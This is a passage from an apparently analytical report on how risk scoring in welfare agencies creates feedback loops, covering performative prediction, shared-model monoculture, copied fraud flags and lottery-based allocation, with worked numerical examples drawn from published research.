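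An agency can correct for selective recording by dividing the number of wrong claims it finds by each claim's chance of being checked. If it checks 120 of North's 1,000 claims and finds 12 wrong, it divides 12 by 0.12 and estimates 100 wrong claims. In South, where it checks 8% of claims and finds 8 wrong, the estimate is also 100. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Ensign and colleagues use a version that discards some findings at random. In the benefits example, it would keep 40% of North's findings and 60% of South's, leaving an average of 4.8 from each. An agency could do this without modifying its scoring software, since the correction changes only the input data.

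Dividing the errors found by the chance of a check fails if a district has no chance of being checked, because zero divided by zero is undefined. Every claim therefore needs some chance of a check, and the simplest way to guarantee that is to choose some checks at random. Suppose the agency sets aside 20 of its 200 checks each round, ten in each district. At a 10% error rate, ten checks find no wrong claims about a third of the time, so one round is nearly useless. Pooled over ten rounds, the random checks would typically give an estimate within about 30 of the true 100 wrong claims in each district. This is crude, but it would show the agency that North and South are much alike. Audits can establish whether agencies keep such a random sample.

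The urn model assumes that investigators find errors at the true rate wherever they look, so it leaves out a weakness of random checks. An investigator who knows that a claim received a high score may read it more strictly and record a late payslip as an error. Reweighting can't remove that bias, so the agency would also have to keep the score from the investigator.

### Predictions that change what they predict

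So far the true error rate has stayed fixed while the records drifted away from it, but a prediction can also change the rate itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such a prediction performative. In their example, a bank charges a borrower more interest because it considers her risky, which makes her more likely to default. A developer who ignores this effect sees only a distribution shift, and usually responds by retraining the model on newer data.

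Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed population assumed in ordinary statistics with a function, D(θ), which gives the population the agency will observe if it uses a model with settings θ. Retraining then becomes a cycle in which the agency uses a model, observes the resulting population, and fits the best model for that population to use next.

Suppose a group of claimants would make mistakes in 6% of claims if nobody treated them as risky. When the agency predicts a higher error rate, it requests more documents, so more documents arrive late or not at all, and the agency records these as errors. Suppose also that each predicted percentage point adds 0.4 points to the observed rate. The agency predicts 6% and observes 8.4%. It retrains, predicts 8.4% and observes 9.4%. After a few more rounds, the predicted and observed rates meet at 10%, and further retraining no longer changes them.

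A model in this position is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best possible model for the population that its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues contrast it with a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss (a measure of prediction error) when each model is judged on the population that it would produce. An agency can find a stable model just by retraining repeatedly, but to find an optimal one it has to know or guess how people would react to models it has never used.

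Their main theorem says when retraining settles, and it involves three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model's settings move by one unit. Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones, so a high value means that the data pin the model down firmly. Smoothness, β, limits how much a change in the data can alter the pull on the model's settings. Retraining settles on a single stable model, from any starting point, if

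ε < γ / β.

The proof shows that after two models are each retrained once, the distance between them is at most εβ/γ times what it was. If that factor is below one, the distance shrinks with every round of retraining, and all starting points lead to the same model.

In the benefits example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the factor is 0.4. The gap between the prediction and its resting point shrinks from 4 points to 1.6 to 0.64. With a factor of 0.9, the gap would take about 22 rounds to shrink tenfold, or 22 years for an agency that retrains once a year. With a factor of 1.2, the predictions would go 6%, 13%, 22%, 32% and keep rising until they reached the ceiling.

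Perdomo and colleagues also show that when any one of the theorem's conditions fails, they can construct cases in which retraining never converges. Retraining may still converge outside those conditions, but the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that it isn't guaranteed to.

### Why a stable model can still be a bad one

In the example, the scoring causes 4 of the 10 percentage points in the error rate. An auditor who compared the stable model with the records would find that its predicted error rate matches the recorded 10%, and would probably approve it. The agency's data would not show that the rate had been 6%.

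The stable model isn't the best one by the agency's own measure, which is the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, counting a claim with a mistake as 1 and a correct claim as 0. The stable model scores 0.09. A model that predicted no errors would score 0.06, because claimants would then get no extra document requests and only 6% of claims would contain a mistake. That model's prediction is too low, but it scores better because it makes claimants' errors rarer and so easier to predict.

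Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the unique stable model can be the worst of all available models, even when retraining is guaranteed to converge. In their construction, a sensitivity between half of γ/β and γ/β is enough for this to happen, and retraining then moves the agency steadily towards the worst model. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other, but Miller and colleagues point out that this distance can be as large as the whole range of possible models. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people's ideas are confirmed because they only voice them to each other.

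A model that is optimal in the sense of minimizing performative risk, the loss on the population the model produces, may still be bad for claimants. The loss measures prediction errors only among people who still claim, so it would fall if a model frightened off everyone with irregular pay, whose cases are hard to judge. A ministry that chose models by performative risk could therefore end up preferring one that drives people away. To prevent this, the ministry would have to decide how heavily to penalize wrongful refusals and lost claimants, because neither the loss function nor the theorem specifies this.

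### Cut-offs and models that never settle

The convergence theorem assumes that people's responses change gradually as the model changes. Benefit agencies mostly act on cut-offs, which make responses jump.

Suppose an agency assigns an adviser to any group with a predicted error rate above 8%. A group makes mistakes in 4% of claims with an adviser and 12% without one. The agency predicts 12%, so it assigns an adviser, and errors fall to 4%. It retrains on the new data, predicts 4% and withdraws the adviser, and errors return to 12%. No prediction matches the error rate that results when the agency acts on it. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler version of this example, in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

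In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the restrictions in the early theorems "patently false in practice". Their other 2026 paper describes public schools in Wisconsin, which helped pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cut-off. Pupils just below the cut-off were much more likely to graduate than the change in score alone would explain.

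*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this problem by having the agency choose at random among several models. A stable mixture of models then always exists, however people respond. The agency can find one with any "no-regret" method, which updates models so that their average loss over time ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. In the adviser example, the agency could use a prediction just above 8% half the time and just below 8% the other half. The pooled data would then average 8%, and retraining on them would leave the prediction unchanged.

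With this method, the agency no longer has to keep retraining its model as claimants respond. But claimants face a lottery over who gets an adviser, and a family that loses the draw makes just as many mistakes as before. The method also requires many deployments. In the later algorithm from Farina and Perdomo, the number grows with the number of settings in the model multiplied by the logarithm of the precision required. For 20 settings and a tolerance of 1%, this comes to about 90, ignoring constants. A shopping website could manage that many, but a benefits agency that approves one new model a year could not.

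### Claimants who adapt to a known rule

The function D(θ) doesn't specify why people's data change. Strategic classification is the special case in which people change their data on purpose. An institution publishes a rule, such as a formula for creditworthiness, and each person then decides whether changing her data is worth the effort. According to *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), the most significant result in this research is that a person takes the action that meets the threshold with the least effort.

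The easiest way to satisfy a decision rule may be honest or dishonest. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either improve, which is hard but certain to work, or manipulate their details, which is easier but may fail. Those closest to the cut-off manipulate. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) follows people through a series of decisions with rising difficulty and reward. It finds decision rules under which gaming is the best policy throughout, so completely unqualified people reach very high levels. Institutions can defend against gaming to some extent by randomising. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) lets an institution announce a set of rules and the odds of each, so people have no single rule to aim for.

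Strategic classification, in which people change their behavior or details to get a better decision, describes benefit claimants only in part. A cleaner who knows the income limit might turn down a shift to stay under it, as the theory predicts. But agencies tend to keep risk scores secret, and she can't target a threshold she doesn't know. Changing her details also isn't always deceptive. If a model wrongly flags her because she shares a flat with her sister's household, an edit that lowers her score makes the decision more accurate. A theory that treats her edit as noise assumes that the original classification was right.

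One part of the theory applies to claimants' AI agents. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit applicants who could alter some details, such as their number of open credit lines, with larger changes taking more effort. In this model, the sensitivity ε is inversely proportional to the effort a given change takes. If software halves the effort of adjusting an application, ε doubles, and a system that used to settle after each retraining may stop settling even though the agency has changed nothing.

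### Several agencies retraining on the same people

The models above concern one agency, but the welfare scenario has several, each of which retrains on data that the others' decisions have altered. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) describes such a system with a table called the reflexivity matrix. Each entry measures how strongly a change in one agency's model can move another agency's best model, and the diagonal entries measure each agency's effect on itself. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks, in the long run, with each round of retraining. If the radius is below one, repeated retraining brings all the agencies to a single stable combination of models.

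Suppose income support and the housing office both serve the group of claimants from before. Each agency's predictions feed back on its own error rate with strength 0.4. They also affect the other agency's error rate with strength 0.3, because a claimant busy finding papers for one office makes more mistakes on the other's forms. The spectral radius is 0.7, which is below 1, so error rates settle. They settle at 20% in both agencies, compared with 10% for an agency acting alone and 6% with no scoring.

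If the cross effect rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the spectral radius becomes 1.1, and in this example the error rates climb without settling. If either agency tested its own model in isolation, it would still measure 0.4 and report a comfortable margin of stability. This is an especially clear case of emergent harm, because neither model is faulty on its own and the instability appears only when the two are analyzed together.

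The direction of influence matters as much as its strength. If the housing office reacts to income support but not the reverse, the radius stays at 0.4 however strong the one-way effect is. With a one-way effect of 0.3, income support settles at 10% and the housing office at 15%. A mistake in income support can affect housing decisions but can't come back larger. In the welfare scenario, the loop closes only when the income-support agent treats the other agencies' negative assessments of the cleaner as confirmation. An agency that ignored assessments derived from its own flags would break the loop.

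Earlier theory combined all the influences into one number, which could flag stable systems as potentially unstable. Suppose four agencies each affect only the next one in a ring, with strength 0.6. The older condition gives 1.2, which is above the threshold of one and so guarantees nothing, but the spectral radius of the influence matrix is 0.6 and the system settles. For a spectral radius above one, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove only that some systems fail. In the systems they construct, every agency that learns from its own local information has a total loss that grows in proportion to time. A radius above one is therefore only a warning, because the matrix contains only the size of each influence, and a system whose influences offset each other may still settle.

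Other results for several decision makers are mixed. Mahrous and Di Pietro cite a 2023 proof by Piliouras and Yu that a stable system can turn chaotic when the learners update too aggressively. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that people who report dishonestly to one institution distort the data for the others, and that accurate predictions can still lead to poor collective results. But Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee for randomised mixtures to many decision makers. This is consistent with the threshold because the guarantee covers the average over all the models used so far. The current models, which claimants face, may keep swinging while that average stays steady.

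None of these papers measures how real welfare agencies affect one another. Mahrous and Di Pietro assume that all the agencies retrain at the same time and that responses change smoothly, which is not the case when there are cut-offs. To estimate one agency's effect on another, the first would have to change its model while the second kept its own fixed and tracked its claims. Neither agency has a reason of its own to do this, so the values 0.3 and 0.7 are illustrations, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

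### When deterred claimants look like falling need

A third feedback loop involves the budget. Suppose that 10,000 people are entitled to a benefit and 7,000 claim it. The agency tightens its checks, and claims fall by 10% a year for two years, to 6,300 and then 5,670. The same 10,000 people are still entitled, but a forecast based on claims would show a 19% fall in need. Meanwhile, the number of entitled people who go without has risen from 3,000 to 4,330.

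This misreading creates a feedback loop only if it causes further withdrawals. In a programme with a fixed budget, a lower forecast can lead to a smaller budget. Where the law obliges the agency to pay everyone who qualifies, a low forecast doesn't directly reduce anyone's payments, so the loop has to work through staffing. If the agency expects fewer claims, it can justify employing fewer caseworkers, so waits grow and more people give up.

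The outcome depends on how strongly staff cuts deter claimants. If every 10% cut in staff drives away 5% of claimants, an initial 10% fall in claims leads to further falls of 5%, 2.5% and so on, and claims level off a little under a fifth below where they began. If a 10% staff cut drives away 10% of claimants, the fall repeats every year and never levels off. The steady 10% decline in the example therefore requires a strong response from claimants, unless the checks themselves continue to deter people. Field studies are needed to measure the actual response.

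Schmitz and colleagues report that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) "explicitly anchors benefit budgets to historical take-up rates". They make the claim in passing, in a paper about surges in demand, and cite the department's guidance on its benefit expenditure and caseload tables. A method for compiling tables of spending and claimant numbers isn't necessarily a rule for setting budgets, so the claim needs better support before it can count as an established case of this loop.

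Even if the historical take-up rate is correct, its effect depends on how the department uses it. If officials know from a household survey that 10,000 people are entitled, they can multiply by the historical rate of 70% and expect 7,000 claims. When they receive only 5,670, the shortfall of 1,330 exposes the feedback loop. If they instead start from the 5,670 claims and divide by 70%, they conclude that only 8,100 people are entitled. This estimate leaves out the missing claimants and so hides the loop.

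Officials could also overestimate need. If claimants' AI agents raised take-up from 70% to 90%, officials who still assumed 70% would estimate from 9,000 claims that nearly 13,000 people were entitled, when the true number was 10,000. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments that can't fund full take-up to reduce benefits. An agency could then cut support because it believed need had risen, when more people were only receiving benefits the law already promised them.

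Random checks on claims correct the records in North and South, but they miss people who never claim. To account for those people, the agency needs an estimate of entitlement that doesn't depend on claims, such as a household survey. Withdrawal can also mislead an agency that samples its claims properly. If 100 honest claimants in North give up and nobody else does, North's claims fall from 1,000 to 900, but 100 are still wrong. Its error rate rises from 10% to 11.1%, and a fair random sample will reflect the increase. In the urn model, a difference of that size is enough to send every later check to North.

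## Models of many agencies making the same mistake

A wrongful refusal does less harm when another agency correctly approves the same person. Suppose three agencies, for income support, housing and childcare, each wrongly refuse 10% of the 100,000 people who are entitled to help from all of them. If the errors are independent, so that one agency's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, all three agencies refuse 100 people (10% of 10% of 10%), and 27,100 people are refused at least once. If the agencies run one model on the same data, all three refuse the same 10,000 people, and nobody else is refused.

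| Wrongful refusals a person gets | People, if errors are independent | People, if the agencies share one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72,900 | 90,000 |
| One | 24,300 | 0 |
| Two | 2,700 | 0 |
| Three | 100 | 10,000 |

Each agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people in both cases, but exclusion everywhere is a hundred times as common with the shared model.

Someone who needs help from just one of the agencies, no matter which, has a 99.9% chance of getting it if the errors are independent, and a 90% chance if the agencies share a model. Someone who needs help from all three is better off with the shared model. Suppose the cleaner can take a new evening job only if she gets a childcare place, a flat nearer the work and enough money to last until payday. Her chance of getting all three is 90% with a shared model and 72.9% with independent errors.

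The two arrangements do equal harm if losing three benefits is exactly three times as bad as losing one. For people without savings, losing three is probably more than three times as bad. A family may cover one missing payment by borrowing from relatives, but they can lose their home if three are missing at once. Sharing therefore seems worse at equal accuracy, although it helps some people.

Real agencies' errors fall between fully independent and fully shared, and a small shared portion has a large effect. Suppose three agencies each wrongly refuse 10% of 100,000 people. If 1% of people have a fault in their tax record that makes all three agencies refuse them, and the agencies' other errors are independent, all three refuse about 1,070 people. That is more than ten times as many as if all the errors were independent, even though nine in ten of each agency's errors still are.

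### How a copied flag gains weight

Agencies that copy each other's flags, as in the welfare scenario, can become far too confident in a mistake. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong, and a scoring model flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 claims, the model flags 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 98 of the 980 correct ones. A flagged claim therefore has a 16 in 114, or about 14%, chance of being wrong.

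If the housing and childcare offices copy the cleaner's flag from income support, an AI agent reviewing her claim will find three flags. Flags are eight times as common among wrong claims as among correct ones, so if the three were independent, each would multiply the odds of error by eight. After one flag, the odds are 16 to 98, a 14% chance of error. A second independent flag would make them 128 to 98, or 57%, and a third would make them 1,024 to 98, or 91%.

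Copied flags add no information, because a claim with one flag gets the other two whether it is correct or wrong. The chance of error is still 14%. An agent that refused every claim whose chance of error it estimated at above 50% would refuse all 114 flagged claims, 98 of which are correct.

Copying also makes agents too confident that a claim is correct. A claim without a flag has about one chance in 220 of being wrong. An agent that counted three copied all-clears as independent would put the chance at about one in 4,500, so some wrongful awards would go unchecked. Officials could make either mistake when they consult a shared list, such as the fraud register that the Dutch tax authority kept, without knowing where an entry came from.

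### Measuring how often everyone fails the same person

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one pest can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend the term to systems that share only components, such as training data. They worry that this could lead to outcome homogenisation, in which the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with.

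Their measure divides the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share one would expect if the failures were independent:

H = (share failed by all) / (failure rate of agency 1 × failure rate of agency 2 × …).

In the opening example, H is 1 for independent errors, 100 for the shared model, and about 10.7 with the faulty tax records.

Bommasani and colleagues divide by the expected rate so that a system's overall accuracy does not hide the people it always fails. But this means a better system can score worse on H. If the shared model's error rate fell from 10% to 1%, the number of people refused everywhere would fall from 10,000 to 1,000, but H would rise from 100 to 10,000. A ministry would need to look at the number of people refused everywhere as well as H.

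A high ratio also doesn't prove that agencies share data or models, because some cases are hard for every agency. Suppose a fifth of claimants have income that is hard to document, and each agency wrongly refuses 42% of them and 2% of everyone else. The overall error rate is again 10%. Even if the agencies use separate data and models, all three will wrongly refuse the same 1,480 or so people, and H will be nearly 15.

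To isolate the effect of sharing training data, Bommasani and colleagues trained one model to predict each of three facts about people in US census data: whether they had a job, their income relative to the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They trained the models either on the same sample of people or on different samples of the same population. The error rates were nearly identical, but the models that shared a sample generally failed the same people more often. There were exceptions, and the gap closed as the samples grew. The effect was also much weaker for racial groups than for individuals, so an audit that compared only groups could miss it.

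These experiments counted any wrong prediction as a failure, including mistakes that would favour a claimant, so they don't estimate how often agencies would refuse the same people. Results were mixed for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In tests on photographs of faces, models trained from scratch failed on the same photographs more often than models adapted from a shared foundation model, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. Later laboratory tests measured the overlap in language models' errors directly.

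### How a more accurate algorithm can worsen the total

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the algorithm is better than what it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and the second firm hires its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

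The same thing can happen with two charities that each have one hardship grant. Suppose three families apply, and a grant would do them 2, 1 and 0 units of good. Each charity's caseworker ranks the neediest family first 57% of the time, and a shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. Suppose ranking errors follow the Mallows model, in which bigger mistakes are rarer. If each charity relies on its own caseworker, the neediest family goes without a grant 11.6% of the time. If both use the algorithm, this rises to 12.7%, and the total good done is slightly lower.

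An error in a shared ranking affects both grants, whereas a second caseworker independently assesses the families who remain. Each charity still does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, even though they would do better overall if both used caseworkers. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on ranking errors, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators that produces this outcome. This can happen without a sudden change in the population, which is the usual worry about monoculture.

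However, the effect is modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight limit on the welfare lost in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk". Raghavan himself has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that critics have overstated the danger.

### The case for sharing a model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) first responds to the worry that monoculture excludes people. If 90 firms each hire a different one of 100 candidates, ten candidates go without a job, and using different algorithms can only change which ten. The same is true of a housing programme with a fixed number of flats, if no family can take two.

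Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm shuts out more people if each decision-maker accepts everyone above a fixed score. They set this case aside for hiring because it would mean that using different algorithms creates jobs. They also accept that sharing an algorithm excludes more people where one person can hold several prizes, as with film awards. Most entitlements have both features. The agency must pay everyone who meets the conditions, and one person can receive income support, a rent allowance and childcare at the same time.

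They also expect competition to limit monoculture, since a firm gains by finding good candidates whom its rivals' algorithm has overlooked. A benefits office has no such incentive, because finding an entitled person whom two other offices have refused gives it one more person to pay. Even with an incentive to differ, some software may keep making similar choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models' choices in coordination games stayed as similar as before when the payoffs rewarded difference, while human players diversified.

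A stronger argument for sharing is that it can improve accuracy. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates and found that firms hired best when they all used the average of every firm's estimates. Firms did almost as well using their own separate estimates, and worse when they all shared one estimate that was only as accurate as a single firm's. Agencies could likewise pool their data and models into one better model.

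Suppose pooling halves the error rate in the opening example, from 10% to 5%. The three agencies now make 15,000 wrongful refusals instead of 30,000, but all three refuse the same 5,000 people, compared with 100 people refused by all three if the agencies had kept separate models with independent errors. If losing two benefits is twice as bad as losing one, the separate models do less harm only if losing all three is more than about six times as bad as losing one. Reasonable people could disagree about how much worse it is, and the answer probably varies between benefits. But Hedden and Raghavan stress that the separate models would not really have independent errors, since people and algorithms alike tend to rely on overlapping information. Greater overlap in the errors strengthens the case for the pooled model.

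A shared model is also easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to detect when outcomes depend directly on one algorithm. One repair then reaches every agency. But a shared model also removes the contradictory decisions that would give a caseworker a reason to look again. In the opening example, 27,000 people receive contradictory decisions when separate models make independent errors, and nobody does when the agencies share a model.

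Hedden and Raghavan suggest that the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that it limits learning. They simulated people who repeatedly choose whichever of two options has the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people stop trying it and never discover the mistake. This happened less often when people were split into groups that didn't share records, because each group had its own chance of finding the better option. Similarly, if every agency refuses delivery workers on the advice of one model, no agency will have records of delivery workers who were correctly paid. Separate models make it more likely that some agency pays them and learns from it, but an agency can get the same information by checking refused claims at random.

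Consistency also has value in law, because people in the same circumstances can expect the same answer. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, give the example of mandatory minimum sentences, which US lawmakers introduced partly to make sentencing more predictable and consistent. But in Woodson v. North Carolina (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must first consider the individual offender. Cen and Raghavan argue that the more harm a mistake would do, the more carefully a decision-maker should check that the person isn't an exception. By that standard, an agency should be most careful about refusals that would leave someone with nothing, but it can't identify those without knowing what the other agencies have decided.

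### What different models cost

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) lists several terms for the same people losing out everywhere, including Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's "systemic exclusion". According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel and Hellman object to such exclusion even when the excluded people do not belong to any recognised social group. They propose making it illegal for one company or its algorithm to dominate an entire sector of hiring or lending.

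Buying models from several companies may do little to prevent shared mistakes if the companies all train on the same data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with a single data set can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. Some mistakes come from random choices in the training procedure, and retraining with new random choices can produce models that fail different people. Other mistakes come from gaps in the data, and retraining on the same data repeats them.

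If one claimant in 1,000 combines a disability pension with seasonal work, and an agency trains its models on 1,000 past claims, there is a 37% chance that the data contain no such person. Every model may then refuse these claimants, however many models the agency trains. The agency would need about 4,600 claims to cut the chance of such a gap to 1%, and about 6,900 to cut it to 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data. They warn that running several models gives "false security" unless the data behind them are independent.

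An agency that cannot get more data can split what it has. Cohen and colleagues draw on an earlier result showing that, if some available rule would classify everyone correctly, two models trained on separate halves of the data have a lower worst-case rate of joint failure than one model trained on all of it and used twice. But each model is weaker because it has less data. Suppose halving the data doubles the error rate from 10% to 20%, and the two models' errors are independent. Two agencies would then both refuse 4,000 of 100,000 entitled people instead of 10,000, but the total number of wrongful refusals would double from 20,000 to 40,000. Splitting the data is therefore worthwhile only if being refused by both agencies is catastrophic.

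If each office collects its own evidence, claimants also have to spend more time applying. The cleaner has to send her payslips three times, and some people will give up. Separate models help only people who apply to more than one office, and Hedden and Raghavan observe that in matching markets, people who can submit more applications tend to be wealthier. Separate models also give people who are not entitled more chances to get an award. If each of three agencies wrongly accepts 5% of them, 14% will get at least one award when the errors are independent, compared with 5% when the agencies share a model.

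### Drawing lots

Agencies could share a model without all refusing the same people if each made its decisions partly at random. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue for this when there isn't enough of something for everyone who deserves it. They follow the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person with a slightly weaker claim to a scarce good should still have some chance of getting it. A weighted lottery gives everyone with a claim some chance, with better odds for people whose claims are stronger.

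Suppose three funds each have 500 grants for the same 1,000 equally needy families. If all three use the same ranking, 500 families get three grants and 500 get none. If each fund draws lots separately, the funds give out the same number of grants, but only about 125 families get none. A single draw shared by all three funds would again leave 500 families with none.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires lotteries when claims are unequal, and say Broome gives no argument for extending them to such cases. They add that a lottery isn't always fairer than giving the good to one person outright. If the fair chances for two people are 90% and 10%, giving the good to the first person is closer to fair than tossing a coin.

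The argument for lotteries has a more basic limit. Broome distinguishes claims, which compete with one another, from rights, which settle what someone must receive. Jain and colleagues include welfare benefits among their scarce goods, and their argument works for a capped grant or a housing list. It does not work for a benefit that the law promises to everyone who qualifies, because holding a lottery would mean knowingly refusing some of them.

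For those benefits, an agency could randomise how it assesses evidence instead. Several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. Jain and colleagues cite a standard census data set for predicting income in which 95% of people have recorded characteristics that occur among both high and low earners. For each claim, an agency could pick at random among equally accurate models, without lowering average accuracy, and use the result only to decide who gets extra checks. The cleaner would then be less likely to face extra checks from all three offices at once. But she might get a check when an identical neighbour doesn't, only because the agency picked her model at random. If claimants could reapply as often as they liked, people who are not entitled could also keep applying until they avoided the extra checks.

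### Flags that carry their source

Copied flags need a different remedy, because more diverse models do not stop agencies from counting the same evidence twice. Each flag could carry a record of which agency raised it, when, from what data and with what error rate. An official who saw three flags with one origin would count them as one and arrive at 14%.

Without such a record, no fixed weight for the second flag is right in every case. Suppose the housing office copies the income-support agency's flag half the time and otherwise makes an independent assessment with an equally good model. When an official sees flags from both offices and can't tell whether the second was copied, the chance that the claim is wrong is about 21%. If the record showed that the second flag was a copy, the chance would be 14%, and if it showed an independent assessment, 57%. The record therefore protects claimants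 like the cleaner and helps investigators concentrate on the claims most likely to be wrong.

The expense is mostly administrative. Agencies would have to agree on a format and measure error rates that many may not know. They would also have to share more about claimants to explain the basis for a flag, which raises privacy concerns. A cheaper rule would require each agency to record its own assessment before it can see any other agency's, though officials could still change their minds afterwards.

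Naming the agency that raised each flag isn't enough to show whether the flags are independent, either. If the housing and childcare offices each run their own model on the same faulty tax record, their flags rest on the same evidence. An official could spot this only if each flag also listed the tax record as its source.

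## Simulations and laboratory tests of AI allocators

Mathematical models show that linked agencies could jointly harm people, but the strength of the links in those models is invented. Researchers can find some of the missing numbers before agencies connect their systems, either by running a scoring model on past cases or by having language models hand something out and recording who gets it.

### Accurate scores and scarce places

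Many public services can't help everyone who would benefit. A child welfare agency has a limited number of caseworkers, and even a benefits office that pays every entitled claimant has a limited number of investigators. Both can use a scoring model to rank people, and the cut-off depends on how many cases their staff can handle.

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, study two groups in such a ranking when one has a slightly higher average risk. Each person has a true level of risk, Z, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The average in group A is higher by a gap Δ. The agency sees only a score,

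Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) ε,

where ε is random noise and ρ runs from 0 (the score is pure noise) to 1 (the score equals the true risk). The agency selects everyone whose score is above a threshold t, which rises as places become scarcer. The disparity D is group A's chance of selection divided by group B's. At high thresholds it grows in proportion to

exp(t · ρ · Δ).

Scarcity and accuracy multiply each other in the exponent, so a more accurate score widens the disparity most when places are few. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and Δ is 0.5:

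| Places available | Selected from A and B, accurate score (ρ = 1) | Selected from A and B, noisy score (ρ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (half of everyone) | 599 and 401 | 540 and 460 |
| 100 (one person in 20) | 74 and 26 | 60 and 40 |

The noise in an inaccurate score works like a lottery that gives group B some of the places. Moon and colleagues call this effect an "unintentional equity buffer", and it disappears as the score becomes more accurate.

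With 100 places, the accurate score selects the 100 people with the highest true risk, while the noisy score selects only about 20 of them. If Z measures need, the noise makes the groups more equal by passing over about 80 of the 100 neediest people. Moon and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a residue of past inequality that remains in the scores after developers have corrected the data. The two interpretations call for opposite policies, and which one applies depends on what the particular score measures.

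Moon and colleagues trained a model on 135,482 US breast cancer patients to predict death from the disease within five years, without telling it anyone's race. If a service had places for the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, it would select 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of White patients. Black patients in these records also died of breast cancer about twice as often as White patients (10.7% against 5.5%). The ranking would therefore send help roughly where the deaths are if a place meant faster treatment, but the same disparity would need much more justification if a place meant a fraud investigation. Moon and colleagues accept that their result applies to both benefits and burdens.

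Their other data set comes from the Children's Aid Society of Toronto, a child welfare agency. A small language model classified 37,201 case notes on 583 families by whether each note recorded progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score was the share of its notes that recorded no progress. The score averaged 0.443 for families served by inner Toronto teams and 0.385 for those served by outer Toronto teams. With places for 55% of families, the agency would select 61% of inner families and 52% of outer ones. With places for 5%, it would select 9.1% and 3.2%, nearly a threefold difference.

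That last ratio is based on 29 families, 16 from inner Toronto and 13 from outer Toronto. The score may also reflect how the teams write, since a team that records every phone call will have more notes without progress than one that records only milestones. The agency didn't use the score to allocate anything.

Moon and colleagues varied accuracy by adding noise to existing scores. More noise reduced the disparity in the simulation and in both real data sets, but random noise will bring the selection rates of almost any two groups closer together. These tests therefore confirm the arithmetic on realistic scores. They don't show that a more accurate tool has widened a gap anywhere, and such a tool might use new information that narrows it. The formula also assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 1. Toronto's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so unless Moon and colleagues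 rescaled them first, the results would already be mostly noise at ρ = 0.9.

A benefits office that checks only the riskiest 5% of claims can put one district under nearly three times as many checks as another because of a modest difference in average scores. When several agencies rank the same people and each agency's score has its own independent noise, the correlation between two agencies' scores within a group is ρ², which is 0.16 when ρ is 0.4 and 0.81 when ρ is 0.9. As each agency improves its own model, ρ rises and the same families increasingly come top or bottom of every list, even if the agencies share nothing.

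Moon and colleagues recommend that agencies report the disparity ratio at several funding levels, to see what a budget cut would do. They also suggest treating everyone in a broad band as equal and drawing lots. In the example above, a lottery for the 100 places among the top quarter would select, on average, 66 people from A and 34 from B. Each of the neediest 100 people would have a one in five chance of a place.

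### Identical people who end up with different scores

Agencies reassess the same people for years rather than ranking them once. *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) simulated repeated assessments by courts and parole officers. Developers usually test these tools by scoring a group of people once and checking a year or two later whether the high scorers were rearrested more often. Laufer objected that this test can't detect how one assessment affects the next. A "high risk" label can lead to closer supervision or the loss of a job, and either can raise the next score.

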